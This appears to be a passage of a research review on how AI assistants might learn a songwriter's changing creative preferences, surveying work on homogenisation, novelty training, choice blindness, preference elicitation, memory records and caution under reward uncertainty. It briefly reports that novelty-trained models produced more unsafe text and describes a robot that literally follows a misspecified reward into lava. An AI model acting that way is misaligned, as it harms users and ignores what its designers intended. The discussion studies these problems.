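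Unrelated answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, which makes 0.8 look very high. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but the raw similarity scores make the repetition look greater than it is.

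Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time, and 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. So did 90% of 2,150 answers from the older models in Jiang and colleagues' study. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has yet measured how often people today would make the comparison if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

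The experiments with prompts are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants more variety. Among answers whose idea could be identified, telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that reward models matched the ratings less well where individual tastes diverged. This makes sameness matter more, because where tastes differ, people can rely less on a reward model to find the answer that suits them.

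### Variety within one person's work and across people

An assistant can make one person's work more varied while making different people's work more alike. Suppose Ana's last three songs have tempos of 60, 70 and 80 beats per minute, and Ben's have 120, 130 and 140. If an assistant persuades both to write their next three at 60, 100 and 140, each covers a wider range than before, but their new songs have the same tempos. A personalised model could have the opposite effect. If it learned that Ana likes 70 and Ben likes 130 and wrote everything at those tempos, Ana's songs would stay as different from Ben's as before, but each person's new songs would all have the same tempo.

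Most experiments have measured variety across different people's work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative, but those stories resembled each other more.

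In *Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that 36 people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used another creativity aid. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays with two related models, only one of which was trained on human feedback. Essays written with that model were less diverse than unaided ones, while the other model had no such effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can narrow what people write, as well as what models write.

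Later experiments found that AI ideas don't always make a group's work less varied. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's design so that the story ideas came from ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as those written without help. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people examples before they came up with their own ideas. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse but no more creative. The non-AI examples came from earlier participants, so the comparison was with people who could borrow from each other, not with people working alone.

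Loss of variety across people therefore seems to depend on what the AI offers and what people would otherwise have used. These experiments collected short pieces in brief sessions, so they can't show whether a songwriter who works with the same assistant for a year would depart less often from their own earlier songs, or whether the assistant's suggestions would come to shape its training data, as recommendations do for recommender systems.

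### Whether the work still feels like the maker's own

A songwriter might accept a narrower range of songs if each one felt more like theirs. In three University of Essex studies, reported in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people who used AI at least twice a week to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how authentic they had felt while making each work.

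| Participants | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people in the US | 6.14 | 4.95 |
| 250 people in the UK | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| 200 people in the US | 6.15 | 5.30 |

In the first two studies, people also felt less connected to work they had made with AI, enjoyed making it less and rated it as less creative. They reported more guilt and shame, but the averages were low (in the UK, guilt rose from 1.4 to 1.8). They put less effort into the work they made with AI, which could explain why they valued it less. When Carson and colleagues controlled for effort in the UK data, the differences in motivation and quality disappeared, but the difference in authenticity remained.

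Carson and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because it contains less of the maker's love. In the UK, ratings of love statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. But when the researchers tried to change how much love people saw in their own unaided work, by having them write about the parts they had or hadn't felt passionate about, neither love nor authenticity changed significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that love is the cause.

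Self-reports are the right evidence for how authentic someone felt, since nobody else can observe it, but they are much weaker evidence that AI caused the difference. Participants chose which works to recall, and people may make the projects they care about most without AI. In the UK study, 59 of the works made alone were crafts, hobbies or DIY, compared with 25 of those made with AI. A general dislike of AI art may also have influenced participants' answers, as Carson and colleagues acknowledge. Feeling authentic also doesn't show how well a work fits the maker's taste, since a songwriter could feel like a fraud about the chorus they like best.

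*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026), a Penn State news report, describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did set writing tasks like those in their jobs. Copying the AI's answers reduced their sense of ownership by nearly 20%, while using it to develop their own ideas produced scores similar to those for unaided work. In the UK data from Essex, by contrast, how central AI had been to a work explained less than 2% of the variation in authenticity. The two studies measured different feelings about different kinds of work, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither tested an assistant that had learned the maker's taste. Such an assistant might produce work that feels more like the maker's own, or it might only make it easier for the maker to stop contributing.

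### Paying for novelty

If preference training favours the familiar, an obvious remedy is to reward novelty directly. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, trained two small language models on people's answers to creativity tests, using 42,058 pairs in which raters had judged one answer more creative than the other. Ordinary preference training gives every pair the same weight. Their method gives a pair more weight if the preferred answer does well on some combination of four scores:

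- diversity, the average distance in meaning between the answer and the other preferred answers to the same prompt
- novelty, the difference between how widely the answer's words range in meaning and how widely the words in those other answers do
- surprise, how improbable a separate language model finds the answer
- quality, the score from an existing reward model

If one pair's preferred answer has a total of 2.4 and another's has 0.8, the first pair counts three times as much in training. The weights never turn a rejected answer into a preferred one, which gives some protection against strange answers that nobody likes.

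The trained models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than larger commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, with little loss of quality. Some improvement was to be expected, because these tests partly used the same formulas used to weight the training. But the models also did well on novelty in NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark with its own measures. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people judged the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise to be more creative than all four baselines. However, each pairing of the five trained versions with the four baselines had only about 16 comparisons, so each result has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Adding the quality score improved quality but reduced the other gains. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce toxic or unsafe text, even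 when the prompt didn't ask for it.

The scores are crude measures of what a songwriter would call new. Suppose the words in a typical lyric are 0.8 apart in meaning on average. A lyric that jumps between tax law and jellyfish might average 0.9, and one that repeats "sea", "wave" and "tide" might average 0.7. Both differ from the typical lyric by 0.1, so they get the same novelty score. A lyric full of typing errors could get a high surprise score.

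Better formulas would not fix the method's choice of reference point. It compares an answer with other people's answers to the same prompt, so its scores, like the votes in CreativePreferences, don't show whether a text differs from its writer's earlier work. Measuring distance from the songwriter's old songs would show how far a draft has moved, but not whether it has moved in the direction the songwriter wants. Suppose songs vary in 100 independent features, and the songwriter wants to move in one particular direction among them. A draft 10 units from the old songs in a random direction will typically have moved only about 1 unit along the songwriter's direction, and is as likely to have moved backwards as forwards.

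*synthetic disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes creative actions as exploratory, meaning that people take them to learn about possible actions and their value. On this view, a change is creative partly because of what the maker is trying to find out, which can't be measured by comparing finished texts. For example, a songwriter might turn from ballads to spoken word because the tunes kept drowning out the words. A draft with even bigger tunes could be just as far from the ballads and get the same novelty bonus, but it would make the songwriter's problem worse.

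## How an assistant can learn what someone wants while the work is under way

An assistant might ask a songwriter what they are trying to find out by writing a song, because the finished song does not show this. The MovieLens forecasts showed that people know useful things about their own taste, but explaining why they like something is a different task from predicting how much they will like it. Psychologists have found that people's explanations can be wrong and that giving them can change what people choose.

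### Why reasons can mislead

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope. About half the students first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, thinking the experiment was over, picked one to take home.

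Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons took one of the paintings (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned the students and asked whether they had hung the poster, whether they would keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, although before choosing they had rated their posters as highly as the others did.

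Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to say what was good about a humorous cat poster than about a Monet. On average, the students gave twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed their reasons. Once the posters were at home, the reasons faded and the students went back to judging as they usually did. A songwriter who has to justify every choice might likewise favour drafts with a catchy chorus, because catchiness is easy to name, and be tired of them a month later.

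The experiment was small, so the gap of 31 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 9 to 54. The loss of satisfaction seemed to occur mainly among students with little art education, though the difference between them and the others could be chance. A professional songwriter may be harder to talk out of a preference. Wilson and colleagues add that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to have the same effect.

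People will also explain choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even including swaps they said afterwards they had suspected. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the one they had chosen wore none.

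The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had 180 supermarket customers compare jams and teas, and secretly switched the samples. Customers noticed no more than about a third of the switches. But when Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), people noticed 80% of the switches if an interviewer had first helped them describe in detail how they chose. So people can sometimes report accurately on their choices, but a box labelled "reason" may not give them enough help to do so.

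An assistant that wrongly records a songwriter's choice could change what the songwriter prefers. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then sometimes presented the rejected photograph as the one they had chosen. People who accepted the swap became more likely to choose that face later. Songwriters know their own songs far better than a stranger's face, and would surely notice if an assistant played them the wrong chorus, but they might not notice if it confused two similar mixes from last month. If it wrongly told them they had preferred the drier mix, they could come to prefer it.

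### When to ask, show or explain

Asking works well for some preferences. Saracay and colleagues, who ran the sweater study, model a person's preferences with CoPref, which divides an item's features into three types. A person can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an experience feature, such as a neckline. For a credence feature, such as fabric, they first need an explanation of how the options differ.

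For a songwriter, the length of the song might be a search feature and the sound of a drum machine under the verse an experience feature. How heavily to compress the vocals might be a credence feature for a beginner but a search feature for a producer. In the sweater study, gender was the only one of the ten features that was of the same type for all 25 people, and 44% of the people had features of all three types. An assistant therefore can't use one fixed list of which features to ask about, which to show and which to explain.

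Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model helps a simulated shopper find clothes, films or books. The shopper has a target, the last item a real customer bought or rated highly, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The model has five conversational turns to ask questions, show items and explain features. It then recommends five items, and the shopper chooses one using only the preferences they have formed by then. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

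None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time with clothes, 46% with films or 20% with books. They were competent at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 28% when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 28% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The models asked plenty of questions, though a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said. But they hardly ever explained a feature unprompted, and they often described their examples using only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models the shopper's history did not help.

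Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best assistants can do now. CoShop also leaves out the hardest part of a songwriter's situation, because its shoppers have a fixed target and never revise a preference once they form it. If someone set out to buy a sweater and came home happy with a coat, the benchmark would count that as a failure. It therefore tests whether an assistant can help people discover what they want, but not whether it can adapt when they change their minds.

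Well-designed questions can help people say more than they would on their own. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe their ideal social media feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would improve or spoil it, while the others revised their descriptions alone with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly. The interviews helped most when people had left their more specific or unusual preferences out of the first description.

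These results don't contradict the poster experiment, because the interviewer asked people what they wanted in particular cases, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed, rather than why they already liked something. An assistant would probably do better to ask a songwriter whether the second verse should have drums than to ask why they liked the first verse.

### One round of preferential Bayesian optimisation

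A songwriter can also guide an assistant by choosing between options instead of describing what they want. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best version of something when only a few versions can practically be tested. In its preferential form, each test is a person's choice between options. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The software estimates how much the person would like each option, proposes options that look promising or that it is unsure about, and uses the person's choice to update its estimates.

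Suppose an assistant has recorded one song at five tempos and has no idea which the songwriter will prefer. It gives every version an estimated value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that versions with similar tempos have similar values. The correlation between two versions' values is 0.6 if their tempos are 20 beats per minute apart, 0.13 if they are 40 apart and 0.01 if they are 60 apart.

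The assistant plays the versions at 80 and 120, and the songwriter picks 120. Assume that the songwriter compares the two values with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, which is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each version's estimate then changes by

0.48 × (correlation with the winner − correlation with the loser)

For the version at 140, this is 0.48 × (0.6 − 0.01), or 0.28, although the songwriter has not heard that version. The standard deviations also shrink, most for the two versions the songwriter compared.

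| Beats per minute | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.28 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 80 | −0.42 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| 140 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |

To decide what to play next, the assistant needs a rule that balances options that look good against options it knows little about. One simple rule adds each option's estimate to its standard deviation and picks the two options with the highest sums. The next comparison is therefore between 120 and 140, which starts the next round.

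This is an efficient way to find a favourite tempo, but it assumes that the songwriter has one. Suppose they change direction overnight and pick 80 over 120 in the morning. The two choices cancel out, and both estimates return to 0. The assistant is now more confident than before its first question that the songwriter likes the two versions equally. Ou and colleagues identify this as a problem in practice, because people may change their objective during the process while the method assumes a fixed one. They add that the method can take many comparisons to reach an answer.

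People can give more information at a time by ranking several options. Ou and colleagues had 360 people each use one of six interfaces to give feedback on text summaries and on the colours of images. They recommend letting people rank a list and show how strongly they prefer one item to another. A songwriter who ranks four drafts gives the assistant six comparisons, but has to keep all four in mind.

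The method also searches only the range that somebody has given it. If the assistant varies the tempo, it will never suggest a choir.

### Selection without a target

In interactive evolution, the software shows a batch of candidates, the person picks one or more, and the software makes the next batch by randomly altering and combining those. This requires neither a fixed standard nor a list of settings. Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's research group launched in 2007, let visitors breed images this way. A small network drew each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position, so one random change to the network could bend or stretch a whole shape. Visitors could publish their images, and others could continue from them.

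In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Joel Lehman describe how Stanley bred a picture of a car. He started from another visitor's picture of an alien's face and noticed, after some rounds, that the eyes had begun to look like wheels. Neither he nor the visitor who made the face had set out to make a car. Other visitors arrived at butterflies and skulls in a similar way, through images that looked nothing like them.

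In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether aiming for an image makes it easier to reach. They took images that visitors had bred and ran the same kind of evolution without people, scoring each candidate by how closely it matched the chosen image. The runs failed to reproduce images that visitors had found without looking for them. This may be partly because resemblance was a poor guide, since the alien's face would have scored badly as a step towards a car. A better score might have done better, but somebody would have had to know in advance which images would lead to the chosen one.

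Novelty search removes the target. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded controllers for finishing near the exit, evolution got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. They then rewarded controllers for finishing far from where others had finished, measured as the average distance to the nearest earlier endpoints. With this reward, which did not depend on the exit's location, evolution solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

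The maze's walls helped novelty search, because a robot that keeps finding new places in a closed maze will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, the search rarely succeeded. The range of possible songs has no such boundary, so rewarding novelty alone would mostly produce new kinds of noise. On Picbreeder, visitors limited the search by dropping whatever did not interest them.

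Picbreeder is good evidence for letting people choose as they go. Visitors did not have to describe what they wanted, and they could change their minds between rounds because only their latest choice determined the next batch. Preferential Bayesian optimisation pools all of a person's choices, which makes it more efficient when their taste is fixed but slower to adapt when it changes.

Picbreeder provides weaker evidence about learning a model of taste from those choices, because it did not build one. It kept no record of a visitor's taste beyond the image on the screen. Its best-known images are also the successes of a large community, so they don't show how often one person's session failed.

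Hidaka and colleagues ran a small music experiment with simulated raters. Rankings did not help overall, but they beat unguided variety for two of the 16 scoring rules, one rewarding very low notes and the other rewarding rising melodies at 150 beats per minute. The model seldom wrote such pieces on its own. Selection may therefore be most useful when someone wants something the generator rarely produces, as often happens in a departure. However, the raters' rules never changed, and two successes out of 16 are weak evidence.

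### Questions made of pictures

Some current tools let people answer questions by choosing from options. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) present APE, a system that helps people describe the image they want. If someone asks for a hiking app icon, APE might ask what the main element should be and show a mountain, a boot and a trail. It changes only the relevant part of the prompt between options, so the user's choice is more likely to reflect that feature. The user can pick an option, write their own answer under "Other", or edit the list of requirements directly.

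To choose a question, APE has a language model imagine many complete images that fit the answers so far. It then calculates how uncertain each remaining feature is and multiplies this by how much the feature matters. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the estimated probability of each answer. Suppose a similar system for songs thinks there is an even chance that the songwriter wants drums. The entropy is 1 bit, and with an importance of 1 the question scores 1. Four equally likely keys have an entropy of 2 bits, but if the key has an importance of only 0.2, that question scores 0.4. If the system is 90% sure that the song should fade out, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and even with an importance of 1 the question scores just 0.47. The system would ask about the drums.

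Wen and colleagues had 128 people create images for tasks such as designing a poster or a dream bedroom. Half used APE and half wrote prompts by hand. The APE group rated their images 19.8% higher for matching what they intended, and did not report significantly more effort. One APE user said it "helped me tease out details I had not thought of". Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word one that included pastel murals and lights under the furniture.

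Asking questions seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen. In a separate test with simulated users and professional design tasks, the average similarity to the target image was 0.47 with the original prompt, 0.60 when a language model asked questions without calculating entropy, and 0.61 with APE.

The study doesn't show whether APE's users discovered what they already wanted or came to want what they saw. Nobody asked them a month later whether they still liked the murals. A language model also generated the options, based on its predictions of what people usually want. Users chose "Other" for only 31 of 676 answers, which could mean that the options were good or that typing was a nuisance. A few users said the options constrained them, and users rated about half of the questions as useful. A songwriter who is departing from their earlier work would have more reason than most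 to choose "Other".

### Recording where a preference applies

Whichever method an assistant uses, it has to decide what to remember. In *Jarvis* (2026), a voice assistant stores lasting facts about a user separately from the conditions of a single task. If someone who normally spends forty dollars on snacks allows sixty tonight, the higher limit applies only to that order. *Pulse* (2026) similarly separates user memory from project memory, and links each revised preference to the one it replaces. An assistant can easily mistake a one-off request for a general preference. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, checks for this error, for example when a user once asked for a piece of code in an older version of C.

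*Agentic Artifact Creation* proposes labelling each preference as stable, a commitment to one project, a provisional choice or an uncertain inference. The user could inspect and correct all of them. The proposal is untested, but we can apply it to the songwriter. Suppose they have been making an album of ballads with one singer, and now start a fast, crowded song with three.

| Record | Status | What to do after the departure |
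|---|---|---|
| "Never use a fake crowd", as the songwriter once said | Stable | Keep it, and ask if the new song seems to call for one |
| "One singer throughout" | Commitment to the album | Keep it for the album, but do not apply it to the new song |
| "Leave out the drums for now" | Provisional | Let it expire with the draft it was about |
| "Likes slow, sparse songs", from 200 verdicts | Uncertain inference | Limit it to the ballads and note the exception |

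If the songwriter later says they are finished with sparse arrangements, the assistant should add a new record and use it instead of the old one, but keep the old one in case they return to that style.

Separate records matter most for the uncertain inference. Suppose 180 of the 200 drafts the songwriter liked were slow. If the assistant keeps a single tally, one fast song lowers the share of slow ones from 90% to 89.6%, and the assistant will go on suggesting slow songs. If it opens a new record for the new song, that record contains only the fast song. It is hard to know when to open a new record. The simplest solution is a button that starts a new project, since the songwriter will probably know that a new project has begun before the assistant does.

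The video system in *Designing with Cinematic Language* changes the status of a preference as evidence builds up. A new preference is "observed", then "tentative" if it recurs, and "corroborated" after consistent choices in similar contexts. Conflicting choices make it "contradicted", and if the conflict persists, the system retires it. The system suggests only corroborated preferences and applies them only if the user agrees.

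Six experts each used the system for five tasks, then compared videos made with and without their learned preferences for six new images. The reported match with their preferences was 77.8%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points because there were only 36 comparisons. The test measured consistency across new images, so it doesn't show what happens when a director wants a new style. Requiring repeated evidence stops the system from overreacting to one odd choice, but also makes it slow to recognise a real change.

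Asking the user to confirm each preference reduces this problem, since they can immediately reject one that is out of date. But the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people may agree with an incorrect record of their preferences. It would be safer to play the drafts it was based on than to show only a one-sentence summary.

Records can also let people mix old preferences. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) shows a user's situational preferences as points on a map, with their general taste as a separate layer that they can turn up or down. The user moves between the points to change what a social media feed shows. One of the five people who tried it suggested that a like or a click should update only the preferences in use at that moment. A songwriter's opinion of a jingle would then not change the preferences recorded for their album.

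### What each method costs and how far it steers

| Method | What it can learn | Cost to the maker | How it can steer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Preferences they can already state | Seconds per answer | Asking for reasons favours what is easy to say |
| Examples and explanations | Preferences they form on seeing or understanding the options | Minutes of attention | The assistant picks the examples |
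| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | The best option in a set range, if taste is fixed | Many comparisons | They never hear anything outside the range |
| Interactive evolution | Where they want to go next | Many rounds of looking or listening | Random changes decide what is within reach |
| Adaptive visual questions | Features of one piece of work | About ten answers each in the APE study | A language model supplies most of the options |
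| Records with a limited scope | Which preferences recur, and where | Occasional corrections | Old preferences become the default |

Learning from selection takes longer with songs than with images. A person can look through 20 rounds of 15 images in a few minutes, but playing the same number of three-minute songs would take 15 hours. John Biles, whose GenJam program evolved jazz solos from a listener's reactions in the 1990s, called this the fitness bottleneck. Twenty-second clips would cut the time to 100 minutes, but a listener can't tell from a clip whether a quiet verse makes the last chorus work. Much of the evidence for learning from selection comes from pictures, so it probably makes these methods look more practical than they would be for a songwriter.

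The easiest way to learn what a songwriter wants depends on how much they have already decided. Early on, a few very different sketches could show them directions they would not have thought to ask for. Once they have chosen a direction, the assistant can settle the tempo or the mix by asking them to compare versions, because their standard for those details is less likely to change within an afternoon. If it does change, the assistant should start the comparisons again instead of averaging the new choices with the old.

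All of these methods can influence what the songwriter ends up wanting. Whether that influence is legitimate is a separate question from how large it is. Researchers could measure its size by giving songwriters the same brief but different first sketches, chosen at random. If, a month later, those who first heard a choir still wanted more voices than those who first heard a drum machine, the sketches would have changed what they wanted. The studies of CoShop, APE and the video system did not make this comparison, so their scores measure how much people liked something or how well they found it, but not how far the system had led them to it.

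## What an assistant should do with an unprecedented option

Suppose an assistant has written two drafts for the songwriter and must decide which to develop. The safe draft is a slow ballad with one singer, much like those the songwriter has accepted before. The bold draft is a fast song with three singers. It is an unprecedented option, meaning it differs from everything the songwriter has judged in a way the learned model has no evidence about. The safe draft is worth 1 to the songwriter. The bold one is worth 5 if they love it and nothing if they don't, and the assistant estimates a 15% chance that they will.

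### Acting on the best guess

The assistant could develop the draft with the higher expected value. That is the safe draft, which has an expected value of 1, while the bold draft's is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. The bold draft would have the higher expected value if its chance of success were above 20%.

The 15% rests on an assumption in the model, because the songwriter's log doesn't determine the weight on extra singers. An equally sensible assumption might have given 25% and reversed the decision. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average of all the rewards a person might have, so it ignores how much those rewards differ.

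An assistant can usually consult someone before choosing a draft. If it can't and must pick one, there is a good argument for relying on the model's estimate of how likely the songwriter is to love each draft. The assistant has to use some number, and a songwriter who cares about average results over many songs has no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for certainty. Developers could also check the estimates by counting how often songwriters love the drafts that the model gives a 15% chance.

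### Caution where evidence is missing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She writes a reward function for this without thinking about lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava, because Alice did not deliberately choose the value the function assigns to lava.

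Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence of what Alice wants, collected in a world without lava. The robot estimates how likely each set of true weights w is:

P(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

φ describes what the robot would encounter in the training world if it followed Alice's reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well other behaviour would have scored under the same weights. The training world has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the fit, and the robot stays as unsure about that weight as it was at the start. The robot then draws a sample of possible weights, finds each route's worst score under those weights, and takes the route whose worst score is highest.

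An assistant could treat the songwriter's verdicts in the same way. In the earlier example, a harmonised song led an old draft by 1 + 2w, where w was the unknown weight on extra singers. If the sampled weights are −1, 0 and 1, the possible leads are −1, 1 and 3. The average lead is 1, so the new song is the best guess, but a cautious assistant keeps the old draft because the worst case is −1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grid included 5% lava. Cautious robots entered the lava less often than literal ones, even when they had only raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains. An assistant that files every new song under a familiar genre would have the same problem, because it would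 lose the signs that the song is new.

The method's weakness is that it avoids good surprises as readily as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The bold draft's worst case is 0, so a cautious assistant would choose the safe draft even if there were a 99% chance that the songwriter would love the bold one. Almost any departure would look bad under some possible weight, so worst-case planning nearly rules out novelty.

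It also needs a point of comparison, since rewards are only relative. The robots did best when they compared each route with their typical experience in training. The songwriter's typical experience is ballads, so an assistant in doubt would go back to ballads. This much caution makes sense for a robot that can't climb out of lava, but the songwriter would lose only about three minutes to a bad draft.

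Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be more useful for deciding when to ask the designer a question. The assistant can do this by playing the songwriter both drafts, at a cost of, say, 0.1 in time and attention. If the songwriter recognises a good draft on hearing it, they take the bold one 15% of the time and fall back on the safe one otherwise:

0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 1 − 0.1 = 1.5

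Trying both drafts is better than committing to the safe one, which is worth 1, or the bold one, which is worth 0.75. It also makes the choice depend less on the poorly supported 15% estimate. If the true chance that the bold draft succeeds is p, trying both is worth 0.9 + 4p, which is more than the safe draft when p is above 2.5% and more than the bold one when p is below 90%. The assistant doesn't need a good estimate of p, only some reason to think it falls between those two values.

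An assistant that writes a hundred candidate songs has to decide how many to play for the songwriter. If each bold draft had an independent 15% chance of success, playing another would be worthwhile until the songwriter had heard about twelve. But the assistant's bold drafts may well fail together, and few people judge a twelfth song as freshly as the first.

### What a better-informed songwriter would want

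Playing the drafts gives the songwriter information they lacked. Some philosophers use this idea to define a person's good. As Norlin (1995) summarizes their view, what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, their situation and the lives open to them.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. This informed version considers what would suit Lonnie as he is, and may want something quite different for himself. Similarly, a songwriter's future self, after years of choral training, might love dense twelve-part harmony and still advise the songwriter's present self to begin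 with three voices.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agree. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and others, reserves this approach for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it. A songwriting assistant is far less powerful, but three of the measures in the 2004 paper are useful for it.

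Distance is how hard it would be to explain the informed wish to the person now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. Spread is how unpredictable the informed wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when a songwriter would ask for the choir if they didn't get it and regret it if they did. Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too eager to run each other's lives. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, his choice stands.

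Connie Rosati made two objections to full-information accounts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The first, as Norlin explains, is that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and the fully informed self may have changed so much that its advice carries no authority for the actual person. The second is that there may be no single informed self to consult, because fully appreciating a life can take the character of someone who lives it, and nobody can have every character at once. A songwriter might recommend spoken word after ten years of it, or choirs after ten years of choral music. If one adviser tried both, the result could depend on the order, as it did for the songwriters who drafted with six instruments and two.

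Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among their motives. The adviser then starts from both what the songwriter enjoys now and the kind of songwriter they hope to become. This helps when the songwriter has such an ideal, but two well-informed successors could still interpret it differently. A defender could also stop requiring one answer and act only where the possible advisers agree. The advisers might agree that the vocals are out of tune but disagree about whether to have a choir.

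A more practical obstacle is that the assistant has to predict what the informed songwriter would want, and it makes that prediction with the same model, which still has no evidence about extra singers. The idea of an informed preference is therefore most useful when the assistant can give the songwriter the information and let them react. Yudkowsky's proposed AI leaves the matter open rather than guessing when it finds a wish too unpredictable or contradictory.

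### A songwriter whose values are still forming

More information may not be enough if the songwriter's values are still changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning what one wants from a change in values, which may leave a person with new preferences that are no better informed than the old ones.

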